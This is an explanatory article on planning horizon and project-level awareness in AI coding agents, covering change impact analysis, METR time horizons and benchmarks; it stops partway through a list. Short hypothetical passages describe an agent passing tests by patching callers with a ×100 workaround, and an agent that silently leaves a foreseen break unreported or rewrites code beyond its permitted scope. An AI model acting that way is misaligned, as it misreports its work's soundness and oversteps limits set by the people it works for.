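# Planning horizon and project-level awareness in AI coding agents

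## How coding agents work, and what it means for them to look ahead

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and add features to existing software. Often they have an agent make a series of changes to the same project, where later changes build on earlier ones. An agent can do well on a single change and still leave the project in a worse state for the next one.

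Two terms describe what an agent needs to avoid this. Project-level awareness is its knowledge of how the parts of a project depend on one another, including rules that aren't written in any single file. Planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when making a choice. Both are hard to define precisely, but some vocabulary and an example will help.

### Repositories, tests and the loop

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of their changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, a set of edits saved together, usually with a short message describing their purpose. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version of the project, and other people can read the edits before accepting them.

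One piece of code depends on another when it needs the other to behave in a certain way. It may call a function in the other piece or read a file that the other piece writes. Or the two may share only a convention, such as treating all dates as London time. A text search would not find this last kind of dependency.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run some part of the project and check the result. It is mainly used to catch regressions, meaning things that worked before a change but not after it. It catches only the regressions that somebody wrote a test for.

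Suppose a company's billing library has a function called `price` that looks up a product and returns its price in cents, so a €12 notebook returns 1200. Two other parts of the library call it. The invoice page divides the number by 100 and prints "€12.00". The checkout adds 499 for shipping and sends the total, 1699 cents, to the card processor. Somebody asks a coding agent to make `price` return euros instead.

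The model in a coding agent only produces text. Software around it, usually called a scaffold, runs the commands in that text and adds their output to what the model reads before its next step. The agent writes a search command, and the scaffold returns the name of the file that contains the function `price`. The agent opens the file, edits the function so that it returns 12 rather than 1200, and runs the test suite. Two tests fail because the invoice now shows €0.12 and the checkout has added 12 to 499 and charged the customer €5.11. The agent reads the failures, repairs both callers, runs the suite again, and opens a pull request once every test passes.

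All of this is visible from inside the repository, but the company's accountant also has a script on another machine that calls the library every night and copies the prices into the accounts. The script reads prices as cents. When it receives 12, a valid number of cents, it records the notebook at twelve cents without an error message. No test fails either, because nobody wrote one for this case.

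A month later the company starts selling abroad and asks for prices in dollars and yen. How much work this takes depends on a choice the agent made in passing, between two versions of price that both satisfy the original request. If price returns a bare number, every caller treats it as euros, and somebody has to find and change each one. Any code that still multiplies or divides by 100 is also wrong for Japan, because yen have no cents in everyday use. If price returns an amount with its currency, callers can read the currency from the result, and much of the new work is in one place.

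Researchers who evaluate coding agents sort tests by their role in a task. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass after it, like a test that price returns 12 for the notebook. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, like the one that checks for "€12.00" on the invoice. An old test that checks that price returns 1200 belongs to neither group, because the requested change makes it wrong. Benchmarks normally score an agent with hidden tests, so it cannot write its code to fit them. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass after the agent's change.

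The agent would get full marks here on a resolve rate computed one task at a time, because the tests don't cover the accountant's script and the task doesn't include next month's request. Some newer benchmarks chain changes together so that early choices can affect later ones.

### Older accounts of the same problem

These issues predate AI. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) used a small program to show how a change that affects only one part of one design can require changes throughout another. The program takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

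The conventional design has a module for each processing step. Four modules read the lines, make the shifts, sort, and print, and a fifth runs them in order. The steps pass tables to one another, so they all depend on how the lines are stored in memory. In the alternative design, each module hides a decision. A line storage module holds the text, and the rest of the program can read a character only by calling a function such as CHAR with the line, word and position.

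Parnas then listed five decisions that might well change and traced how far each change would spread. A new input format would require changes to one module in either design. Revising the decision to pack four characters into each machine word would mean editing every module of the conventional design, but only the line storage module of the alternative. He concluded that designers should begin with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one a module that hides it.

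In the billing library, "amounts are in cents" is such a decision. Nothing hides it from other code, so the invoice page, the checkout and the accountant's script all depend on it directly.

Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs. This matters for measuring agents because a test suite runs the program, so two versions of the billing library can pass the same tests and differ only in how much work the next change will take. His evidence is a worked example, not a measurement. He thought a good programmer could build the whole system in a week or two, and he said that his view of the second design as easier to understand was subjective.

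Parnas assumed that programs would have to change. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large systems such as IBM's OS/360, tried to explain why. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), he proposed several laws. Under the law of continuing change, a program that people use to deal with some part of the world must keep changing or become steadily less useful, because that part of the world changes. Under the law of increasing complexity, the structure of a changing program deteriorates unless somebody works to maintain it. Lehman generalised from a modest number of large systems, so his laws are less certain than those of physics. Still, they suggest that requests like the one for dollars and yen are normal for a billing library, though an agent cannot know which requests will come or when.

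In a 1992 experience report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, Ward Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, provided that a rewrite soon pays it back. The danger is in leaving it unpaid, because all the time people spend working around code that is not quite right counts as interest. Programmers now use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that a change made today imposes later, and "code debt" to mean the part of it that lies in code that works but is hard to build on. Taking on some debt can be reasonable. A bare number of euros may be the right choice for a company that needs the change by Friday, if somebody remembers that the code will need rewriting.

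### Defining awareness and horizon

In the billing example, project-level awareness would include knowing that the invoice page divides by 100, that the checkout adds a shipping charge in cents, and that a script outside the repository reads prices every night. It would also include knowing the general rule behind these facts, that every amount in the library is a whole number of cents. This rule may not be written down in any file, in which case a new programmer learns it by reading enough of the code or by making a change that violates the rule.

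The word "working" in the definition excludes knowledge that the agent doesn't use. For example, an agent might correctly list the functions that call price when asked, but then edit price without opening any of them. Its knowledge of the dependency has had no influence on the edit.

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks, whereas awareness concerns the current state of things. Within one task, the horizon is measured in steps. An agent might look up the callers of the price function before changing it, because it expects to have to repair them. Or it might add a new function beside the old one, move the callers over one at a time and delete the old function last, so that the library works throughout. In both cases, the agent chooses its present step with a later one in mind. Across tasks, the horizon is measured in later changes. If the agent returns an amount with its currency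 because it expects the company to sell abroad, its horizon reaches at least one change beyond the present task.

Either horizon can be long while the other is short. An agent may order forty steps correctly but deliver code that returns a bare number, which makes next month's work much harder. Another may choose a good return type but break the checkout during the task and notice only ten steps later. Awareness can also vary separately from both horizons. An agent might know about every caller and the accountant's script but never consider foreign sales.

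Since the definition requires choices that "take account of" the future, one way to test for it is to give the agent the same request in two versions of a project that differ only in what is coming. For example, one version could include notes about a planned launch in Japan, and the other could include notes that the company sells only in Germany. If the agent writes the same code in both, the planned launch did not affect what it did. Researchers can run a similar test within a task by changing a later requirement and checking whether the early steps change. Both tests measure behaviour, while a separate line of research studies the latent programming horizon, which is how many steps ahead researchers can predict properties of the future program from the model's internal state.

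### Context windows, written plans and METR's time horizon

A context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A large window helps because the agent can hold the invoice page, the checkout and the price function in view together, but it does not determine how the agent uses that text. Even a very large window would not contain the accountant's script, because the script is not in the repository. An agent with a small window can still be aware of the wider project, since it can search for the callers of price, note what it finds and move on.

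Many agents write a plan before they start, but the length of the plan is not a reliable measure of how far ahead the agent is looking. A typical plan for the billing task might be to change the function, update the callers, and run the tests. Those steps would fit almost any task and don't mention currencies, and the agent may abandon them as soon as something unexpected happens. An agent can also choose a return type with next month in mind without writing that down. A plan is some evidence about the horizon, but only the agent's later choices can show whether the plan had any influence.

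The likeliest confusion is with the "time horizon" published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, most often 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve. In its simplest form the curve is

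ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln(t)

where t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that METR fits to that agent's results. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = e^(a/b). At 80% the left side is ln 4, which gives a shorter time, e^((a − ln 4)/b).

Measured time horizons have risen very fast. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

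A time horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. It doesn't mean that an agent looks 16 hours ahead, or that it works alone for that long, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. There is also no sharp cutoff at the time horizon beyond which agents fail. When GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

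A long time horizon probably implies, to some extent, a long planning horizon within a task. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be solved independently. An agent that never looked beyond its next step would struggle with that kind of debugging. But the time horizon measures only whether the agent succeeded, and an agent can succeed by planning well or by trying things quickly and recovering from its mistakes.

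METR's number barely measures the planning horizon across tasks or project-level awareness. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents with no background. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Nobody builds on the code after a run ends. In METR's terms, the billing change is a short task, perhaps half an hour for a newcomer, but that estimate doesn't include the accountant or next month.

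Estimates of time horizons also call for some caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's estimates. The doubling time, meaning how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10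 hours might really be 4 or 23.

The way models are trained is another reason not to expect foresight across tasks to rise in step with METR's number. Developers have made models better at coding largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, this works well where a program can check the answer and less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A test can confirm in a second whether price returns euros, but it may take a month to find out whether the return type was a good choice, and by then a dozen other changes will have made its effect hard to isolate. This argument is about training incentives and does not show that agents lack the ability to look ahead.

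### Where the definitions come under strain

An agent might foresee nothing but run every test after every edit and repair whatever breaks. On the billing task, it may finish with the same code as an agent that looks ahead, and their resolve rates would then be the same. Does the first agent still lack anything the second has?

By the definitions, the agent's planning horizon within the task is close to zero steps, since it edits first and finds out the consequences afterwards. But it does gain awareness of the project, because once the checkout test has failed, it knows that the checkout depends on price. Good programmers often work this way. When feedback takes little effort to get and arrives before the task ends, it can replace foresight, and spending an hour predicting the result of a ten-second test run would waste time.

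The substitution fails wherever feedback is missing or late. For example, no test covers the accountant's script. If the checkout's tests use only whole-euro prices, they won't reveal that ten items at €0.10 can add up to 0.9999999999999999 in floating-point arithmetic, a problem the library did not have when it counted in whole cents. The repair can also cause problems. The quickest way to make a failing test pass is to write price × 100 in each caller, which restores the old number where the old code expects it. All the tests then pass, but the library has euros in one place and cents in the others, and whoever adds yen next month has to work out which unit each part uses.

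The opposite kind of agent builds for requests that never come. Asked to support euros, it delivers a currency system with exchange rates, rounding rules for forty countries and a settings file, but the company keeps selling notebooks in Germany and never needs the rest. An agent that does this in every project, whatever the notes say about future sales, is following a habit. It doesn't meet the definition of planning ahead, because its choices don't take account of what comes next. The pair of projects described earlier would reveal this habit, because the agent would write the same code in both.

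An agent that always returns an amount with its currency, out of a habit picked up from well-designed code in its training data, would also fail that test. Its users would still benefit, because a good habit can reflect the foresight of the programmers who wrote that code, even if the agent doesn't look ahead at all. Whether the agent is looking ahead or following a habit may not matter to someone who only wants a maintainable billing library. It matters when a project is unusual enough that the habit leads to the wrong design.

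An agent can still count as looking ahead if its prediction turns out to be wrong. If the notes announce a launch in Japan and the company later cancels it, the agent that prepared for yen acted reasonably on what it could know. It should be judged on whether the evidence available at the time justified the work of preparing, and the amount of work varies enormously. Parnas found a mistake in his own preferred design, where the circular shift module guaranteed the order of its results although the other modules did not need it to. The guarantee ruled out some simpler systems without any benefit. His remedy was to promise less, and much preparation for the future works the same way. Keeping the currency inside one small type adds a few lines, but somebody must read, test and maintain forty sets of rounding rules even if no customer ever needs them.

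Finally, suppose the agent's instructions are to edit only the price function and its callers. While reading the project's setup notes, it learns that the accountant imports prices every night. It now has good reason to think that its edit will corrupt the accounts, but it isn't allowed to change what needs fixing.

It could rewrite the import anyway, stop and ask, finish the task and mention the danger in the pull request, or finish and say nothing. Foreseeing a problem is separate from having the authority to fix it. An agent that makes the permitted edit and writes "this will break the nightly import" shows as much awareness as one that repairs the script, and usually behaves better, since the accountant may have reasons or plans the agent doesn't know about. The choices that count towards a planning horizon must therefore include what an agent reports and asks, as well as what it edits.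 Most scoring covers only the code, so an agent that warned, one that kept quiet and one that never noticed the line in the setup notes could all submit the same edit and get the same score under hidden tests.

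## Working out which code an edit affects

In the billing example, the agent didn't learn that the invoice and the checkout depended on `price` until their tests failed, and it never learned about the accountant's script. Software engineers prefer to predict what an edit will disturb before they make it, a task they call change impact analysis. The field is decades old, and *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) cites a survey of roughly 150 approaches.

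Change impact analysis starts from a seed change, the edit that somebody sets out to make. The goal is to find the impact set, the parts of the project that need attention or behave differently because of the seed. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) separate the two by cause. A change that a bug report calls for is a seed, and code that has to change only because of a seed is impacted. For example, if somebody fixes a bug by changing how a method sorts its results, callers that relied on the old order are impacted because they need edits too.

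An edit can change the behavior of other code that doesn't itself need editing. Most research datasets leave such code out because they record only what developers edited in the same commit, and this affects how to interpret every score below.

### How tools estimate an impact set

Many tools start with a static dependency graph, which they build by reading the code without running it. Each function, class or field is a node, and the links record relations such as "calls" or "inherits from". The tool starts at the edited node and follows links to the functions that call it, then to their callers. Each further step finds more of the affected code, but also more code that the edit doesn't affect. The same links can help a tool choose which regression tests to rerun.

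Program slicing works on individual statements. A forward slice starts from one value and collects every statement that the value might influence. A forward slice from the result of `price` would include the checkout line that adds 499 for shipping but not the line that prints the customer's name. Slices are more exact than a graph of functions, but they take more computation.

A tool can also look at which code has changed together in the past. If developers have usually edited the invoice page whenever they edited `price`, the next edit to `price` will probably require a change to the invoice page too. This can catch a shared convention that no link records. But developers often put unrelated edits in one commit, and the tool can't tell these from related ones. In *From Seed to Scope*, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) describe a bug fix in Apache Ivy, a tool that fetches the libraries a Java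 project needs. Three of the files in the fix had changed together in eight earlier commits. Only one of those commits changed just the three files, and the others changed as many as 282 files.

A tool can also compare the words in the code, assuming that two functions that both mention shipping and cents are probably related. Or it can run the program and record what executes after the changed code. This is accurate for the code that the tests exercise but doesn't cover the rest.

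Coding agents mostly rely on text search to work out which code an edit affects. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that the leading commercial assistants search by keyword, read the matches and search again. In a pilot on 20 tasks, the team gave an agent an optional tool for looking up calls, but it mostly kept using text search. They then wrote the callers and parent classes into the source files as comments, where the agent could not avoid them. The agent became 2.2 percentage points better at finding the functions it had to fix and needed 1.6 fewer rounds of interaction.

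### Effects with no link in the code

Static analysis has trouble with calls whose targets are determined only when the program runs. For example, a program can assemble a function's name from pieces of text and then call the function by that name, a technique called reflection. No line of the calling code contains the full name, so neither a dependency graph nor a text search will connect the call to the function.

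Configuration causes similar trouble. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a single timeout in a settings file may affect a database connection pool, a circuit breaker (a component that stops calling a failing service) and a load balancer, all in different modules. An engineer would trace the setting to each place that uses it, but an agent that searches by keyword has to rediscover every link, and the value may have different names in different places. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications* (2026) points out that changes to the files that control how a project is built also tend to have effects well beyond the files a developer modifies.

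An edit can also affect users outside the repository, like the accountant. A change that stops existing uses of a library from working is called a breaking change. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that more than 40% of changes to the public functions of Python packages are breaking. The maintainers of a package usually can't list the programs that depend on it.

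Seedat collected public accounts of failures in which no code linked the change to the damage. In March 2023 an automatic security update to the operating system underneath Datadog's services deleted network routes and took 50–60% of its Kubernetes nodes (the machines running those services) offline. None of the applications' source code mentioned the operating system image. In another case, a monitoring alert defined in a separate repository refers to a measurement by name. If somebody renames the measurement, the alert matches nothing and never fires. No error message appears, so the engineers may assume that nothing is wrong.

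Seedat's remedy is to add such things to the graph, by reading deployment files and alert rules as well as code, and to combine the graph's links with text similarity. The evidence so far comes from five test changes to a toy payment system with 13 parts. The combination found every affected part, but fewer than half of the parts it flagged were actually affected. Links alone scored better overall, which is unsurprising in a system where nearly every effect follows a link.

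### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a predicted impact set with three numbers. Precision is the share of the named parts that really are affected. Recall is the share of the affected parts that the prediction named. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the billing library has grown, and changing `price` from cents to euros now affects five parts: the invoice page, the checkout, a discount calculator, the accountant's script and a settings file that gives the minimum order in cents. The agent names four parts. It is right about the invoice page, the checkout and the discount calculator. It is wrong about the fourth, a page that calls `price` only to sort products from cheap to expensive, because dividing every price by 100 doesn't change their order. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6. F1 is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67.

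F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit every use. A false alarm like the sorting page may take the agent a few seconds to read and dismiss, but missing the accountant's script may corrupt a month of accounts. An agent that can quickly check the code it flags should accept lower precision to get higher recall.

Studies usually compute the scores for each commit and then average them, so a published F1 may differ from the F1 calculated from the published precision and recall. A commit with no correct names adds a zero to the average.

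Yadavally and Nguyen compared the main approaches on the same 100 bug-fixing commits from Apache Java projects. One was Athena, the tool from *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2024), which combines a dependency graph with a neural model of the code's text. Their own tool, RIPPLE, gathers candidates from change history and the dependency graph. It then has a language model write a plan from the bug report and pick out the methods the fix would affect.

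| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change history | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Dependency graph | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| Text similarity | 11.9% | 25.2% | 13.1% |
| Athena | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

The dependency graph found almost two thirds of the affected methods, but more than nine in ten of the methods it flagged were unaffected. Even so, 54% of the commits included at least one affected method with no dependency link to the seed. Change history scored poorly overall, but in 21% of the commits it found an affected method that the graph had missed.

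RIPPLE can also trade precision for recall. It samples several answers from the model and normally keeps only the methods that appear in all of them. When Yadavally and Nguyen kept every method that appeared in any answer, recall rose from 36.3% to 51.3% and precision fell from 28.2% to 17.5%.

### CodePlan: a growing list of edits still owed

*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that acts on an impact set. It uses static analysis to decide where to edit and GPT-4 to make the edits one at a time.

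The introductory example in the CodePlan paper involves a change to a library for complex numbers. One of the library's functions used to return a pair of numbers and now returns an object. In the project that uses the library, `func` calls that function and `process` calls `func`.

1. It reads the whole project and builds a dependency graph of calls, imports, inheritance and uses of fields. It enters the seed edit, to `func`, in a second graph of edits still owed.
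2. It takes an owed edit and assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the code to change, an outline of the surrounding class, related code, and the earlier edits that made this one necessary, with the reason for each.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the code, or answers that no change is needed, and CodePlan puts the result back into the project.
4. It compares the old code with the new, classifies the change and applies a fixed rule. A change inside a function's body affects the callers only if it alters an object they can also reach. A change to a function's inputs or return type affects every caller, as well as the matching methods in parent and child classes. A new field affects the code that sets up objects of that class.
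5. It adds the affected code to the graph of owed edits. Here `func` has a new return type, so CodePlan now owes an edit to `process`.

The cycle repeats until no edits remain. CodePlan then runs the compiler for C# projects or the type checker Pyright for Python projects, and any errors start another round of edits. For each edit, CodePlan uses the dependency graphs from both before and after the change, because after a function is renamed, the updated graph no longer links it to callers that still use the old name.

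The baseline gave GPT-4 the same kind of context but had no plan. It made the seed edit, then repeatedly ran the checker and fixed whatever the checker reported. Bairi and colleagues compared the two on six projects, treating the developers' actual edits as the correct result.

| Project | Places to edit | Of which follow-on edits | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company project 1 (C#) | 151 | 110 | 0 | 69 |
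| Company project 2 (C#) | 438 | 375 | 0 | 101 |
| Public project (C#) | 58 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Public project 1 (Python) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Public project 2 (Python) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Public project 3 (Python) | 11 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

CodePlan got five of the six projects to pass the checks, and the baseline got none. On the last two Python projects, the baseline found no follow-on edits because Pyright, the checker, reported nothing. In one, the seed edit added an input with a default value, so the old calls were still valid. In the other, a function began to expect an extra entry in a dictionary that its callers passed to it, which Pyright doesn't check for. CodePlan followed the links to the callers and had GPT-4 decide whether they needed changing.

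The C# baseline had a different problem, because a compiler reports where it detected a mismatch, which may not be where the code needs repair. If the seed edit changes a method in a child class so that it no longer fits the parent class, the compiler reports the error at that method, and the easiest repair is to undo the seed edit.

These are the cases from the billing example in which feedback is missing or misleading, and looking ahead clearly helped here. But the evaluation covered only six projects, and the baseline was weaker than a present-day agent, which can also run tests and search for callers. The team also evened out differences in coding style by hand before scoring. CodePlan's rules worked out which distant code an edit would affect, so GPT-4 never had to.

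A further experiment tested how much context GPT-4 needed for each edit by removing the related code and the earlier edits from the prompts on the first company project. CodePlan still directed GPT-4 to the affected code, but after three rounds the system had missed 30 of the 151 places and edited 54 that needed no change. GPT-4 often left a function unchanged because the prompt didn't explain why it should change. In other cases it wrote a new method when one already existed elsewhere.

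### Asking GPT-5 directly

A more direct test is to describe a seed change to a model and ask what else must change. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) did this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*. They chose 40 commits from 14 Apache Java projects. Each commit changed one to five Java source files. Two of the researchers independently labelled the seeds and linked each change to the changes it caused, then settled their differences, which gave 192 pairs of linked changes.

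In the first experiment, the models received the names of the seeds and a link to the project as it stood before the commit, and they could explore the project by web search. In the second, they also received the diff, which shows the lines that the seed edit added and removed. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it gave the exact full name of an affected method, field or class.

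The median F1 was zero for both models in both experiments, meaning that each model got no names right on at least half of the commits. The third-quartile F1 rose from 0.22 without the diff to 0.40 with it for GPT-5, and from zero to 0.04 for GPT-5-mini.

It makes sense that the diff helped. In one commit, the seed changes a field called `loadCounter` from a plain integer to an `AtomicInteger`, a counter that several threads can update safely. A program has to create such an object before using it, so the code that sets up the class must change too. The name `loadCounter` doesn't indicate this, and in the first experiment the models had only the name, so they had to predict how the code would change before they could predict what the change would affect.

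Web search was also a poor way to read a project. In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini opened none of the project's folders for 22 of the 40 commits. A coding agent with the files on disk could search for every use of `loadCounter` in a second. The study measured what the models could infer with awkward access to the code, and they might do much better with ordinary tools.

### Adding a model to static analysis

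The same group's later system, katIA, starts with static analysis and then uses a language model to correct the result. For this study, Stengg and colleagues labelled a larger dataset of 263 commits from 22 Apache projects. They classified its 1,931 changed methods, fields and classes as seeds (498), impacted (1,327) or unrelated to the bug (106).

The static step collects whatever is directly connected to a seed, such as the methods that call it, the methods it calls, or the methods that read and write a field. It doesn't follow indirect links or reflection, and it finds nothing if the seed is a new method. The model then receives this list with the seed changes and the bug report, and may add or remove names.

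In the single-prompt variant, the model does this in one call. The multi-agent variant splits the work into three calls. The first "agent" gathers evidence for and against each candidate, the second revises the list, and the third formats it as required. None of the three can open the project's files, so they are agents in a much weaker sense than the coding agents discussed here. The scores below count exact full names.

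| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis only | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| Three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

With a single prompt, Gemini mainly filtered the static list, doubling its precision and leaving recall about the same. The three-agent variant found noticeably more of the affected code. It took a median of 11.2 seconds per commit rather than 0.6 and cost 13 times as much, though still less than a cent. The variant differs in several ways, including the number of calls and the written evidence passed between them. Stengg and colleagues did not test these separately, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

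Qwen had the best score among the single prompts, but it gave the same answer in all three runs for only 110 of the 263 commits, while Gemini did so for 262. An agent that lists different dependents each time is hard to rely on, even if its average score is good.

The static step in Stengg and colleagues' study found only 23.5% of the affected code, while the dependency graph in RIPPLE's evaluation found 64.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies chose their seeds, the code where each search starts. Stengg and colleagues picked theirs by reading the bug reports. For RIPPLE, Yadavally and Nguyen took the changed method with the most links to the other changed methods, which favours any tool that follows links. Their graph also included every method in the same class as the seed.

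### What a low score shows

A model could score an F1 of 29% because it can't foresee the effects of an edit or because the answer key is wrong. There is good evidence that the keys are imperfect.

For the katIA dataset, three experienced Java programmers first labelled the same 100 commits independently. For a typical pair, the code that both called impacted was 51% of the code that at least one did. That is about the same overlap as in the billing example, where the agent's list and the true list had three of six parts in common and the agent's F1 was 0.67. An expert scored against another expert's labels would therefore get an F1 of roughly two thirds. The experts also had an easier task than the model. They only sorted code they already knew had changed, about seven items per commit, while the model had to pick from a whole project, which can have thousands of methods.

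An answer key drawn from commits also leaves out affected code that nobody edited. If the developer who changed `price` repaired the invoice, the checkout and the discount calculator but forgot the settings file and the accountant, the key has only three parts. An agent that correctly names all five then has a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75, while an agent that misses the same two as the developer gets a perfect score. Qin and Xie (2026) warn that the labels in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, which includes 58 tasks of finding the other files that an edit affects, may also leave out useful files.

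Exact names are also a problem when the seed requires new code. A model may predict that a class will need a helper method but can only guess what the developer will call it. The katIA dataset also excludes commits with no impacted code, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises an edit that affects nothing else.

None of this explains a median of zero, or the whole gap between 29% and two thirds. RIPPLE provides some evidence of a real weakness in judgement. The candidates it collected before consulting the model included 76.8% of the affected methods on average, but its final answers included only 36.3%, so the model often rejected correct methods. The model was given short summaries of the methods rather than their code, and keeping only unanimous answers removed some correct ones. But keeping every answer raised recall only to 51.3%. About half of the commits on which RIPPLE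 found nothing, when Yadavally and Nguyen inspected them, involved similar edits made for the same purpose in places with no direct link between them.

Comparisons within one dataset are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because every method is graded against the same flawed answer key. It is fairly safe to conclude that showing GPT-5 the diff helped and that models outperform a bare list of linked code. It is less clear how well a current coding agent would do, because these studies used older or cheaper models and gave them little or no access to the files. Few researchers now test this skill by itself. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that understanding a change, which includes analysing its impact, was a separate task in 16 of 60 code review datasets from before the era of large language models, but in only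 one of the 31 since.

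## How well agents understand the structure of a whole project

Unlike the models in those impact studies, a coding agent can open any file, but only part of a large project fits in its context window. *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured six open-source repositories in tokens, the word fragments that models read. Django, a framework for building websites, came to 6.2 million tokens, about six times the largest context window in production use. Requests, a small library, came to 150,000.

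An agent rarely needs all of a project's code at once. The median bug fix in three Python projects edited two files. In Django, the edited files and those directly linked to them by imports typically made up 2.7% of the Python code, or about 115,000 tokens. That fits in a current context window, but the agent has to find the relevant files, and imports often don't lead to them. Sehgal and colleagues found that 47% of the pairs of files changed in the same commit had no direct or indirect import link and no link through test names.

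### Searching, opening files and using a map

Keyword search is the usual way for an agent to find code. *ContextBench* (2026) measured how well this and other methods work, using 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. For each task, experienced developers started from the accepted fix and marked the code that somebody would need to read to write it. The benchmark then recorded what each agent looked at. These are the results for five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of the tasks:

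| Agent | Main way of searching | File precision | File recall | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Plain shell commands | 71% | 68% | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file commands | 54% | 73% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file commands | 40% | 73% | 49.0% |
| Agentless | Similarity of meaning | 35% | 61% | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the repository | 34% | 72% | 51.2% |

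*ContextBench* concludes that elaborate search tools add little because they found few extra relevant files and many irrelevant ones. However, Prometheus resolved the most tasks despite having the lowest precision, so reading irrelevant code may do less harm than missing relevant code. Agents also failed to use some of the relevant code they read. On the benchmark's measure of this loss, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43.

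A repository map can save some of the searching. It lists the project's files and functions and how they connect, but leaves out most of the code. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes a tool that builds such a map by parsing the code and offers the agent 14 kinds of query. An agent with this kind of map could find out what calls `price` without opening a file.

A map of a project can become inaccurate as the agent edits the code. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that renames a function. An index that is only partly updated may return the function's new code along with a link from a caller to the old name. This mixture matches no version of the project that ever existed, whereas a completely old answer would at least be consistent.

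### Theory of Code Space

An agent may read all the right files without working out how they fit together. Theory of Code Space, a benchmark from March 2026, tests this by asking agents to describe a project's architecture as they explore it. In *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, the benchmark's author traces the idea to a study of whether models can build mental maps of simple grid worlds they only partly see.

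A program generates each project, so the benchmark has an exact answer key. The projects have roughly 30 Python files and process data in a chain of stages. The key is a typed dependency graph, in which each link between modules has one of four types:

- One file imports another.
- One module calls a function in another.
- A settings file or registry connects two modules, with no import statement between them.
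- Data flows from one stage to another through separate code that runs the stages.

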